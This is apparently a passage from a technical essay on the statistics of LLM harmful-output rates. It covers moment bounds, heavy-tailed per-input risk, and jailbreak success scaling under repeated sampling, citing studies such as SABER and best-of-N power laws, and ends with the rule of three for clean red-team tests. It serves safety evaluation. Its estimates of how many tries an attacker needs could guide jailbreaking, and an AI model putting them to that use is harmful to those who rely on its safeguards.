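If a developer knows only that each of n queries has a failure probability of μ, the chance of at least one failure could be as low as μ, which happens when the queries all fail together or not at all. The chance is highest when no two queries fail together, and it then equals nμ, as long as nμ is no greater than 1. For 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is between 0.0001% and 10%.

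### A lower bound from pairs of failures

Information about how often failures occur together gives a better lower bound. For any count K with a finite, positive mean square,

P(K ≥ 1) ≥ E[K]² / E[K²].

This is called the second-moment bound because the mean of K² is the second moment of K. Let I again be 1 if K is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Since K = K · I, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives (E[K])² ≤ E[K²] · E[I²]. I² equals I, so its mean is P(K ≥ 1), and dividing both sides by E[K²] gives the bound.

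In the batch example, K is 1,000 with probability 0.0001 and otherwise 0. E[K]² is 0.1² = 0.01, and E[K²] is 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100. The second-moment bound is therefore 0.01/100 = 0.0001, which equals the true chance because every batch has the same size.

The lower bound can be far below the true chance when outbreaks vary widely in size. Suppose that 90% of outbreaks produce one failure and 10% produce 9,991. The average size is still 1,000 and the true chance is still 0.0001, but E[K²] rises to about 998, so the lower bound falls to about 0.00001, a tenth of the true chance.

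For n independent queries, the lower bound is approximately nμ/(1 + nμ). If the average rate μ is one in a million, the bound is 0.091 for 100,000 queries and 0.5 for a million, while the true probabilities are 0.095 and 0.632. For ten million queries, the bound is 0.909, well below the true 0.99995 but still informative, unlike the first-moment bound.

*Modern Discrete Probability* (Roch, 2023) presents the two methods as complementary. A small mean proves that failures are unlikely, but a large mean does not prove that they are likely, because all the failures might fall in a few rare deployments. The second moment measures this concentration and equals E[K] plus the expected number of ordered pairs of different queries that both fail. A developer who knows only μ cannot calculate the second term, but could try to estimate it from records of incidents in which several users received harmful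 answers.

### Counting harmful inputs instead of failures

The first-moment bound can also apply to an evaluator's uncertainty about a model. Let K now be the number of harmful inputs among the N inputs that the model accepts. If r is the evaluator's average degree of belief that an input is harmful, taken over all N inputs, the expected number of harmful inputs is Nr. Consistent beliefs then require that

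P(at least one harmful input exists) ≤ Nr.

This bound can be useful for a short, fixed list of questions. Suppose a chatbot accepts 1,000 questions and an evaluator gives each one a one-in-100,000 chance of being harmful. The evaluator should then put the chance that at least one is harmful at no more than 1%, even if they expect the same fault to affect several questions.

An expected count below 1 also means that at least one of the models the evaluator considers possible has no harmful inputs. Otherwise every possible count would be 1 or more, and so would the average. The lecture notes *First and second moment methods* call this the first moment principle and use it to prove that objects with certain properties exist. The principle does not show that the actual model has no harmful inputs.

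The bound is exact if the evaluator is sure that at most one input is harmful. In the Alignment Research Center's example of a function that is equally likely to fail on one input or on none, the expected number of failing inputs is 0.5, which is also the chance that one exists.

For free text, N is usually far too large for the bound to help. Nazeri and colleagues define a prompt as a sequence that fills the model's context, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 8,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ such sequences. The expected number of harmful inputs is less than 1 only if the evaluator's average degree of belief is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰.

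Some definitions of safety do cover all of these inputs. In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) call a model safely aligned only if its probability of harmful output is at most a small threshold ε on every input. A single exception means the model fails this definition, so an evaluator using the first-moment bound to show that a model probably meets it has to add up the chance of an exception over every possible input.

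Catastrophic inputs can exist even when the estimated average rate is extremely low. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If a different feature of the model controls each respect, each feature is active with probability 1 in 100, and the features are treated as independent, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. Across the 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely 20-token prompts discussed earlier, the expected number of catastrophic prompts is still 10⁶⁰.

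Even when the expected count is this large, the chance that any harmful input exists can be small. For example, an evaluator might think there is a 1% chance that training left a flaw that makes the model answer harmfully whenever a prompt contains a certain two-token phrase. About 2 × 10⁹¹ of the 20-token prompts contain the phrase, so the expected number of harmful prompts from this flaw is 2 × 10⁸⁹, but the chance that the flaw produces any is only 1%. As with the jailbreak that spread among users, the harmful cases occur together because they share a single cause.

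Failures with a shared cause appear in tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examined failures on questions made from templates with changeable parameters. The failures were spread roughly evenly across the values of parameters such as names, drinks and locations, but were strongly concentrated at a few values of some other parameters. If a particular number causes a model to fail, changing the name and the drink produces many more failing questions with the same cause.

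The evaluator can reduce the problem by counting possible flaws instead of prompts. If there are 50 possible flaws, each with a 0.1% chance of being present, the first-moment bound gives at most a 5% chance that the model has any of them. This bound holds however many prompts each flaw would affect, but it covers only the listed flaws. The evaluator still has to add the probability that harmful inputs exist for some other reason, and a low average rate does not establish that probability.

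## What changes when a few inputs carry most of the risk?

A model with a low average rate may have a small risk of harmful output on every input or a large risk on a few. For a fixed μ, the way p(x) varies across inputs determines how many inputs are harmful, how close the bound from Markov's inequality is to that number, and how much repeating a request raises the chance of a harmful output.

### Three meanings of "heavy-tailed"

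Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if rare large values account for much of the total, as the largest fortunes do for wealth. Researchers who study harmful outputs use the term in more than one sense.

A "heavy tail" can mean that a few inputs have a much larger p(x) than the rest. In the strict mathematical sense, p(x) cannot have a heavy tail, because that requires unbounded values and a probability never exceeds 1. The important property is how p(x) spreads over orders of magnitude below 1. If one input in 10,000 has p(x) near 1 and the rest have p(x) near 10⁻⁸, the rare inputs account for more than 99.9% of the average, μ.

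The term can also mean that many inputs have p(x) very close to 0. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a heavy left tail. These inputs add almost nothing to μ, but they matter when someone sends the same input thousands of times, because they are the last to produce a harmful answer.

Finally, the harm done by each output can be heavy-tailed. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 harmful answers each cause $100 of damage and the last causes $10 million. That one answer does 99% of the damage, but it adds no more to μ than any other, because the judge's verdict doesn't record how much damage an answer does. Angell and colleagues had a judge score answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted every score of 0.75 or more as harmful. Even the full score only measures how well an answer helps a malicious user, not how much damage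 follows. Someone who cares about total harm therefore needs separate rates for different levels of severity, like those in *ERRORQUAKE*.

A model can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, if p(x) is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0.0001 on all the rest, those few inputs carry about half the risk, but p(x) is not especially close to 0 on any input.

### How tight Markov's inequality is

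Markov's inequality limits the share of harmful inputs to μ/τ. To see how close this comes to the true share, suppose that p(x) is never below some minimum t₀ and that

P(p ≥ t) = (t₀/t)^a for t between t₀ and 1.

The exponent a determines how quickly the share of inputs with p(x) ≥ t falls as t grows. When t increases a hundredfold, this share falls by a factor of 10 if a = 0.5 and by a factor of 10,000 if a = 2. Under the formula, a share t₀^a of inputs has p(x) equal to exactly 1.

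The mean of p(x) is the area under this curve from 0 to 1. It equals 2√t₀ − t₀ for a = 0.5 and 2t₀ − t₀² for a = 2. Setting t₀ to 10⁻⁸ in the first formula and 10⁻⁴ in the second gives two models whose averages are both about 0.0002.

| | Heavy tail (a = 0.5) | Light tail (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate μ | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Median p(x) | 0.00000004 | 0.00014 |
| Markov's limit on inputs with p(x) ≥ 0.5 | 4 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
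| True share of inputs with p(x) ≥ 0.5 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 4 in 100 million |
| Part of μ that comes from these inputs | 65% | 0.015% |

The limit is within a factor of 3 of the true value for the heavy tail and 10,000 times too high for the light tail. In 10,000 new queries, each model has an 86% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. The chance that those queries include an input with p(x) ≥ 0.5 is 76% for the heavy tail and 0.04% for the light tail.

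Two things make Markov's limit too high. Some of μ may come from inputs below the threshold, and the harmful inputs may lie above the threshold instead of exactly on it. The limit exceeds the true share by a factor of

(mean p(x) of the harmful inputs / τ) ÷ (part of μ that comes from harmful inputs).

For the heavy tail this is (0.914/0.5) ÷ 0.65, or about 2.8. For the light tail it is (0.75/0.5) ÷ 0.00015, or 10,000. The term in parentheses cannot exceed 1/τ, which is 2 here, so almost all of the error for the light tail comes from the small risks of ordinary inputs.

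A heavy tail makes the limit tighter at some thresholds but not at others. At τ = 0.001, Markov's inequality limits the share of inputs at or above the threshold to 20%. The true share is 0.3% for the heavy tail and 1% for the light one, so the limit is closer to the true share for the light tail. As τ rises, the limit gets closer to the true share if a is below 1 and further from it if a is above 1.

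Concentrated risk has the opposite effect on the first-moment bound, making it looser. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that spread among users, failures came in batches of 1,000, so the bound was 1,000 times too high. Both results are forms of Markov's inequality, which is exact only if the quantity always equals either 0 or the threshold. The threshold for the number of failures is 1, and a batch can far exceed it. When the threshold for p(x) is 0.5, p(x) can be at most twice the threshold, because it cannot exceed 1.

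A developer who has found some harmful answers can get an idea of whether the model is heavy-tailed or light-tailed by sending the same inputs again. If a random input has produced a harmful answer, the chance that it produces another is the mean of p(x)² divided by μ, which is 67% for the heavy-tailed model and 0.1% for the light-tailed one. The chances differ because the first harmful answer probably came from one of the few dangerous inputs in the heavy-tailed model, but from an ordinary input in the light-tailed model.

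### How much measured rates vary

Angell and colleagues made the most direct measurements, on 313 harmful requests. Their full results cover five small open-weight models, all trained to refuse such requests.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
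| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An input with p(x) = 0.0001 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, while one with p(x) = 0.00001 has about a 10% chance. The last column is therefore a rough count of requests with p(x) above 0.0001. Most requests reach that level for Llama-3.1-8B, but fewer than a fifth do for Olmo-3-7B.

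The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples per request. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples it had given harmful answers to more. A test with one answer per request would not have shown that Llama-3.1-8B has a small but nonzero rate of harmful answers on more requests than Qwen2.5-7B does.

Mistakes by the judge could account for part of the last column. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Olmo-3-7B's result suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than this, at least on that model's refusals. But Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges like theirs are fallible, and a claim about very small values of p(x) requires a judge whose error rate is smaller than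 those values.

In the rewording experiment described earlier, xAI's language model Grok-3 wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. On the question where Phi-4's estimated rate rose from below one in a million to 0.19, Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.0002 to 0.45.

A few hundred ordinary samples are too few to measure rates as low as 10⁻⁷, so these figures come from importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe version of the model and reweights them. The researchers could check the higher rates directly, and on a subset of 100 requests they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the wording with the highest estimated rate.

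| Model | Original wording: requests with a harmful answer | Riskiest version: requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This comparison shows that versions of the same request can have very different harmful-output rates. It does not show that rewording a request tends to make it more dangerous, because the highest of 25 values will usually be above a single value chosen in advance, even if the original wording is no safer than the others on average.

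If the other 24 versions of the question had kept Phi-4's original rate, the average over all 25 would have been about 0.0076, and one version would have accounted for more than 99.9% of it. A developer who tested five of the 25 at random would have had an 80% chance of missing that version and so estimating the average at less than one in a million.

Kapoor and colleagues' method discards improbable continuations, which makes it less suitable for very small rates. A search that keeps 95% of the probability at each step is guaranteed to cover only 36% of the total after 20 tokens. That is enough to find a rate of 0.2, but the search could easily miss a rate of 10⁻⁶.

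These measurements cover only harmful requests. Most queries in ordinary use are not harmful requests, and p(x) is probably much lower for them, so p(x) is likely to vary more across all inputs than within these test sets.

### Repeated tries of one input

A user who gets a refusal can send the same request again. For one input, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. The average of this over D is the chance of success for someone who draws one input at random and sends it k times. It is never more than the chance with k fresh inputs:

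average success after k tries ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

To prove this, consider the chance that all k tries are harmless, (1 − p)^k. As a function of p, this is a curve that bends upwards, so it never goes below the straight line that touches it at p = μ:

(1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − μ)^k − k(1 − μ)^(k−1) · (p − μ).

Averaging both sides over the inputs removes the last term, because the mean of p − μ is 0. The average chance that all k tries are harmless is therefore at least (1 − μ)^k, an example of Jensen's inequality. For two or more tries, the two sides are equal only if every input has the same p(x).

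The average success rate is also at least μ, because k tries succeed at least as often as one. With μ = 0.001 and 1,000 tries, it must therefore be between 0.1%, if failures follow Model B's pattern, and 63%, if they follow Model A's.

The inequality also gives a lower limit on μ. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests within 10,000 tries, so its average rate on them must be at least about 0.00013, ignoring sampling error and mistakes by the judge. The true average could be much higher, because a few requests with large rates would raise μ without adding much to the 74.0%.

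The Beta distribution, a standard choice for describing how a probability varies, covers cases between equal rates and all-or-nothing failures. It has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 99.9 the mean is 0.001, but the median is only about 0.000006, and 42% of inputs have p(x) below one in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the exact average success for this distribution:

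1 − [Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The following table compares this with a model that has p(x) = 0.001 on every input.

| Tries k | Success with equal rates | Average success with the Beta spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 37% |
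| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 60% |

With the Beta spread, it takes about 2.2 million tries to reach 63%, compared with 1,000 tries when the rates are equal. The first few hundred tries succeed on the more vulnerable inputs, and later tries go mostly to inputs with a very low p(x).

This distribution has many inputs with p(x) near 0, but fewer than one in 10³⁰ has p(x) as high as the harmfulness threshold τ = 0.5. Slow growth in success over many tries is therefore not evidence that a few inputs fail most of the time.

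If a user picks a random input and sends it 1,000 times, the average chance of getting at least one harmful output in the two models from the discussion of Markov's inequality is about 17% for the light tail, close to its upper limit of 18%, and only 0.6% for the heavy tail. Concentrating the risk on a few inputs protects against people who repeat an ordinary request, but it makes harmful output much easier to get for anyone who learns which inputs are dangerous.

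### Why average success follows a power law

In tests with many tries per request, the share of requests with no success after k tries often falls roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. This is puzzling because, for any single request with chance p of success on each try, the chance of no success is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so much faster.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked at data from earlier experiments with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For every problem and request, the chance of no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, even where the average followed a power law. They attribute the power law to averaging over inputs with very different success rates. After k attempts, nearly all inputs with p(x) well above 1/k have produced a success, and nearly all those with p(x) well below 1/k have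 not. The share of inputs without a success is therefore roughly the share with p(x) below 1/k, and how fast it falls depends on how many inputs have p(x) near 0.

Suppose that the density of inputs near p = 0 is C · p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the share left after many tries is about

∫ C · p^(b−1) · e^(−kp) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b).

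Substituting u = kp gives the right-hand side. The upper limit of the integral is extended to infinity because large values of p contribute almost nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near 0 must have this form. For the Beta distribution, b equals α.

A smaller exponent b means that success rises more slowly with additional tries. The researchers fitted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded once most have. For text requests, b ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. Halving the fitted quantity takes about 15 times as many tries for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four times as many for GPT-4o mini. The fitted curves put the average success rate after 10,000 tries at about 55% for Gemini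 1.5 Pro and 96% for GPT-4o mini.

Each try in these experiments also changed the request at random, so p is the success rate of the whole procedure, not of one fixed text. The tries were also not fully independent, because the original experimenters ran them in batches of 60 and stopped once one succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues expect this to have only a minor effect on their results.

One model, Llama 3 8B IT (a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained to follow instructions), did not follow a power law. The share of requests that had not succeeded after k tries fell faster than any power of k. Every request succeeded within the 10,000 tries, so there was no large group of inputs with success rates near 0 to slow the average decline.

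Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a general rule that covers both cases. Let p_min be the lowest value that p(x) approaches, and assume that the share of inputs close to it follows a power law. The share left after k tries is then roughly proportional to

(1 − p_min)^k · k^(−ν),

where a larger ν means that fewer inputs are close to the minimum. If some inputs come arbitrarily close to p = 0, the first factor is 1 and only the power law remains. If even the safest input has a rate above 0, the exponential factor eventually dominates. With p_min = 0.001, no more than 0.005% of inputs can be left after 10,000 tries.

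Halder and colleagues observed this kind of change in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Without an attack, the model was almost certain to answer most of the harmful requests safely. Under one attack, even the safest requests had only about a 90% chance of a safe answer on each try. At that rate, fewer than one request in 30,000 would get only safe answers in 100 tries. A stronger model still followed a power law under attack.

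A finite list of requests can follow a power law only over a limited range. If every request has some chance of producing a harmful answer when sampled, the share that has not yet produced one falls exponentially once k is well above 1 divided by the lowest p(x). If p(x) is exactly 0 for some requests, the success rate levels off below 100%. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), an earlier account that also used a Beta distribution, includes a maximum success rate for this reason.

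Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the pattern may also arise partly because benchmark designers deliberately include problems with a wide range of difficulty, and because researchers take more interest in results that form a neat power law. Ordinary queries may not have the same distribution near 0.

### Predicting many tries from a few

Sending every request thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer tries. The obvious method is to estimate p(x) for each request from its observed success rate and put that into 1 − (1 − p)^k. This fails for requests with no observed successes, because it estimates p(x) as 0 and predicts that they will never succeed. A request with p(x) = 0.002 has an 82% chance of no success in 100 tries but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

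Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit one Beta distribution to the counts for all requests together. Their method, SABER, chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. Requests with no successes then count as evidence about how many inputs are near 0, without each getting an estimate of exactly 0. If s is the share of requests that succeeded within k tries, the prediction for K tries is

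1 − (1 − s) · (k/K)^α.

The researchers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests across 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. The researchers also report a goodness-of-fit check that supports using a Beta distribution.

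The formula is an approximation for large numbers of tries, and it is less accurate when the average is low. For the Beta distribution above, with a mean of 0.001, the average success after 100 tries is 6.7%. Even with the correct α of 0.1, the formula predicts 26% after 1,000 tries, while the true figure is 21%. Feng and colleagues correct for this by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to both k and K, which brings the prediction to 21%. Their own tests involved attacks with much higher success rates, where β was small and the correction made little difference.

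They also predict how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Using data from 200 tries per request, they predicted that 95% success would take 466, 382 and 197 tries in three settings. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They say risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies the reverse. Going from 80% to 95% success takes 16 times as many tries if α = 0.5 and 256 times as many if α = 0.25.

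A ranking based on one try can change after several. In one comparison, the attack with the lower success rate on the first try had overtaken the other by the 15th. The same effect reversed the order of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Some earlier studies fitted a straight line to average success on logarithmic scales and extended it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that the points on such a line all come from the same samples and have unequal errors, which ordinary regression ignores. A more serious problem is that the first tries may reveal nothing about the inputs that matter later. Suppose that 99% of requests have p(x) = 0.1 and 1% have p(x) = 0.000001. The first 20 tries look almost the same as they would if every request had a rate of 0.1. Someone who assumed that rate for every request would expect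 fewer than one in 30,000 to remain unsuccessful after 100 tries, but 1% would.

Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution to the counts and found this more accurate than a method that Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed. The earlier method sorts the observed rates into bins, and in a test on simulated data it put too many inputs near 0. Several researchers worked on both papers.

Their other improvement concerns which requests to sample. To predict success after k tries, they calculate that the ideal number of samples for an input is proportional to

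√(p · (1 − p)^(2k−1)).

This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so for a prediction about 1,000 tries, the most useful inputs to sample have p(x) near 0.0005. Finding out whether an easy request has a rate of 0.25 or 0.75 wastes samples, because a request with either rate is practically certain to succeed within 1,000 tries. Nobody knows p(x) in advance, so the method keeps sampling the requests that seem hardest. It worked well on simulated data with a few very hard requests among many easy ones, but on real data the researchers could not clearly separate its benefit from that of the Beta fit.

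These predictions assume that p(x) stays the same on every try. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use earlier answers to improve their next attempt, and such attackers may succeed much sooner. Most of the tests extend the number of tries only about tenfold, so they don't show whether a fit to 100 tries would hold for a million.

A good fit near p = 0 is also weak evidence about inputs with a high p(x). If one input in 10,000 changed from p(x) = 0 to p(x) = 1, the average success rate after any number of tries would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. That change would be too small to see in SABER's results, but it would add 0.0001 to μ and create inputs that count as harmful at every threshold. Forecasts of the worst input therefore rely on extreme value theory, which uses the largest values of p(x) in a sample.

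## What does a test with few or no failures prove about the average?

The bounds so far assume that μ is known. In practice a developer has only a test result, often a clean one, meaning that the judge found no harmful output. A clean result sets an upper limit on μ, but the limit is usually too high to rule out failures in a large deployment.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws m fresh inputs from D and samples one output for each. Each trial fails with probability μ, so the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − μ)^m. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 queries has a 59% chance of showing no failures in a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

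The 95% upper limit on μ is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − μ)^m = 0.05 gives

μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research group of the security company APIsec, credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For 520 clean trials, the limit is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 queries.

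The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If μ is above the limit, a clean result has less than a 5% chance. The probability that μ is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test.

A deployment of n queries has nμ expected failures, so m clean trials allow up to 3n/m.

| Clean trials m | 95% limit on μ | Expected failures allowed in a million queries |
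|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 300 million | 0.00000001 | 0.01 |

The test has to be 300 times as large as the deployment to hold the expected number of failures to 0.01, which keeps the chance of any failure to at most 1% by the first-moment bound. A deployment of a billion queries would need 300 billion trials without a failure.

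An evaluator can also start from a prior belief about μ and update it using the test results. If every value of μ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before the test, then after m clean trials, the chance that the next n are all clean is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). After 1,000 clean trials, that chance is 50% for the next 1,001 trials but only 0.1% for the next million. An evaluator who expected a low rate would calculate a higher chance, but much of that confidence would come from the prior belief rather than the test.

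### When a test finds a few failures

The rule of three is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson limit, which covers any number of failures. For f failures in m trials, the 95% upper limit is the value of μ at which the chance of f or fewer failures is 5%:

Σ C(m, i) · μ^i · (1 − μ)^(m−i) = 0.05, where i runs from 0 to f

and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of m. When m is large and f is small, the limits are approximately as follows.

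| Failures f | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0/m |
| 1 | 1/m | 4.7/m |
| 2 | 2/m | 6.3/m |
| 5 | 5/m | 10.5/m |
| 10 | 10/m | 17.0/m |

One failure in 1,000 trials gives an observed rate of 0.1% and an upper limit of 0.47%. A two-sided interval, which also gives a lower limit, splits the 5% error probability between the two limits. With no failures in m trials, its upper limit is 3.7/m, so a developer should state which kind of interval a report uses.

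These limits apply to one fixed model. If a developer finds a failure, retrains the model and tests it again, the earlier trials don't count towards the new limit, because they came from a model with a different μ.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. For one model, 299 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%.

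### The same problem in older software

Engineers of aircraft and other safety-critical systems faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their work on the problem began with requirements for a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

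*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) observes that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its dependability requirements. The same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concluded that no statistical method could feasibly confirm failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in failures as programmers fix bugs, still required too much testing.

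A developer of language models can run many copies at once, so 300 billion trials need not take centuries. But they would require about 300 times as much computation as answering the billion queries, and a judge would have to label every output.

### Harmful inputs that the test misses

If every trial uses a fresh input, the rule of three holds however p(x) varies, because each trial still fails with probability μ. But the rule limits only the average. Suppose a model always fails on a class of inputs that makes up 1 in 100,000 of D and never fails otherwise. A test of 1,000 random inputs misses the whole class 99% of the time. The rule then gives an upper limit of 0.003, which is correct because μ is 0.00001. But the model still fails on every input in the class, or about ten times in a million queries.

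Sampling each input k times does little to help find such a class. For any one input, the chance of k harmless outputs is (1 − p(x))^k, which is at most 1 − p(x) and equals it when p(x) is 0 or 1. A model with all-or-nothing failures therefore passes a test of m inputs with probability (1 − μ)^m, whatever k is. If a tester samples 100 outputs for each of 1,000 inputs and all are harmless, the limit on μ is 3/m, or 0.003, without assumptions about how p(x) varies. Counting the outputs as 100,000 trials would give a limit of 0.00003, which is correct only if every input has the same p(x).

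The share q of inputs with p(x) ≥ τ has a similar limit. A harmful input gives at least one harmful output in k samples with probability at least 1 − (1 − τ)^k, so after a clean result

q ≤ 3 / (m · [1 − (1 − τ)^k]), approximately.

For τ = 0.5, this limit is 6/m with one output per input and close to 3/m with ten, after which more outputs make almost no difference. Sampling more outputs per input helps much more at low thresholds. For τ = 0.01, the limit falls from 300/m with one output to 4.7/m with 100, though it can never go below 3/m.

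Repeated sampling improves the tester's knowledge of the inputs in the test. If k outputs for an input are all harmless, the 95% upper limit on that input's p(x) is about 3/k. Each limit allows a 5% chance of error, so about 50 of 1,000 such limits could be wrong. Broadwater used repeated sampling on a set of about 90 prompts and found that models with similar scores on shallow tests could have substantially different failure rates. Even if those prompts had been random draws from D, inputs that always fail could make up 3.3% of D and still have a 5% chance of being absent from the set.

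Test reports do not always make clear whether they give a rate per prompt or per response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and on one of the four prompts about half of them were bad. If a single bad response was enough for a prompt to count, between 5 and 18 of the 1,640 responses were bad. The model card does not give the exact number. Users receive single responses, so the share of bad responses is closer to μ than the share of prompts with a bad response.

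Near-copies of a prompt cause a milder version of the same error. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and ρ = 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as 153, and the limit after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. This correction is designed for variances, so it is only a rough guide when a test has no failures. If each family's failure rate follows a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit is about 1.2%.

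### Limits on quantiles and tail averages

When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, a tester can bound the share of outputs with high scores as well as the mean score. The argument behind the rule of three applies here too. With 95% confidence, no more than about 3/m of all outputs score higher than the highest of m test scores. If the highest toxicity score among 1,000 test outputs is 0.4, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of all outputs score above 0.4.

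A quantile doesn't measure how bad the outputs beyond it are. The tail average, called conditional value-at-risk in finance, is the mean score of the worst outputs, such as the worst 1%. If one model scores 0.01 on every output and another scores 1 on 1% of outputs and 0 on the rest, both have a mean of 0.01, but their averages over the worst 1% are 0.01 and 1.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses limits of this kind to choose between system prompts. In one example, a company wants to be 95% sure that the 80th percentile of its chatbot's toxicity scores is at most 0.125. The method returns the system prompts that meet this condition, and the company picks the one with the most helpful answers.

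Limits on the average score of the worst outputs, like limits on the mean, depend on how many outputs are tested. If 1,000 outputs all score 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, up to 0.3% of outputs could still score 1, so the average of the worst 1% could be as high as 0.3. The average of the worst 0.1% could be as high as 1, so the test sets no limit on it.

### How much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind

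Kaur treats a test as evidence for choosing between two possible rates, an elevated rate μ₁ and an acceptable rate μ₀, which in most of the examples is half of μ₁. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − μ₁)/(1 − μ₀)]^m ≈ e^(−m(μ₁ − μ₀)).

An evaluator updates on the result by multiplying the odds of elevated risk by Λ. For μ₁ = 0.001 and 520 clean trials, Λ is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would give the elevated rate a 44% chance afterwards.

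Halving the odds requires Λ ≤ 0.5, which means that the elevated rate μ₁ must be at least about 1.4/m. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that a tester could feasibly run, and that many clean trials would not halve the odds if the elevated rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. The formula is sound, but the ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. With 700,000 trials, the minimum rate would be about 2 in a million.

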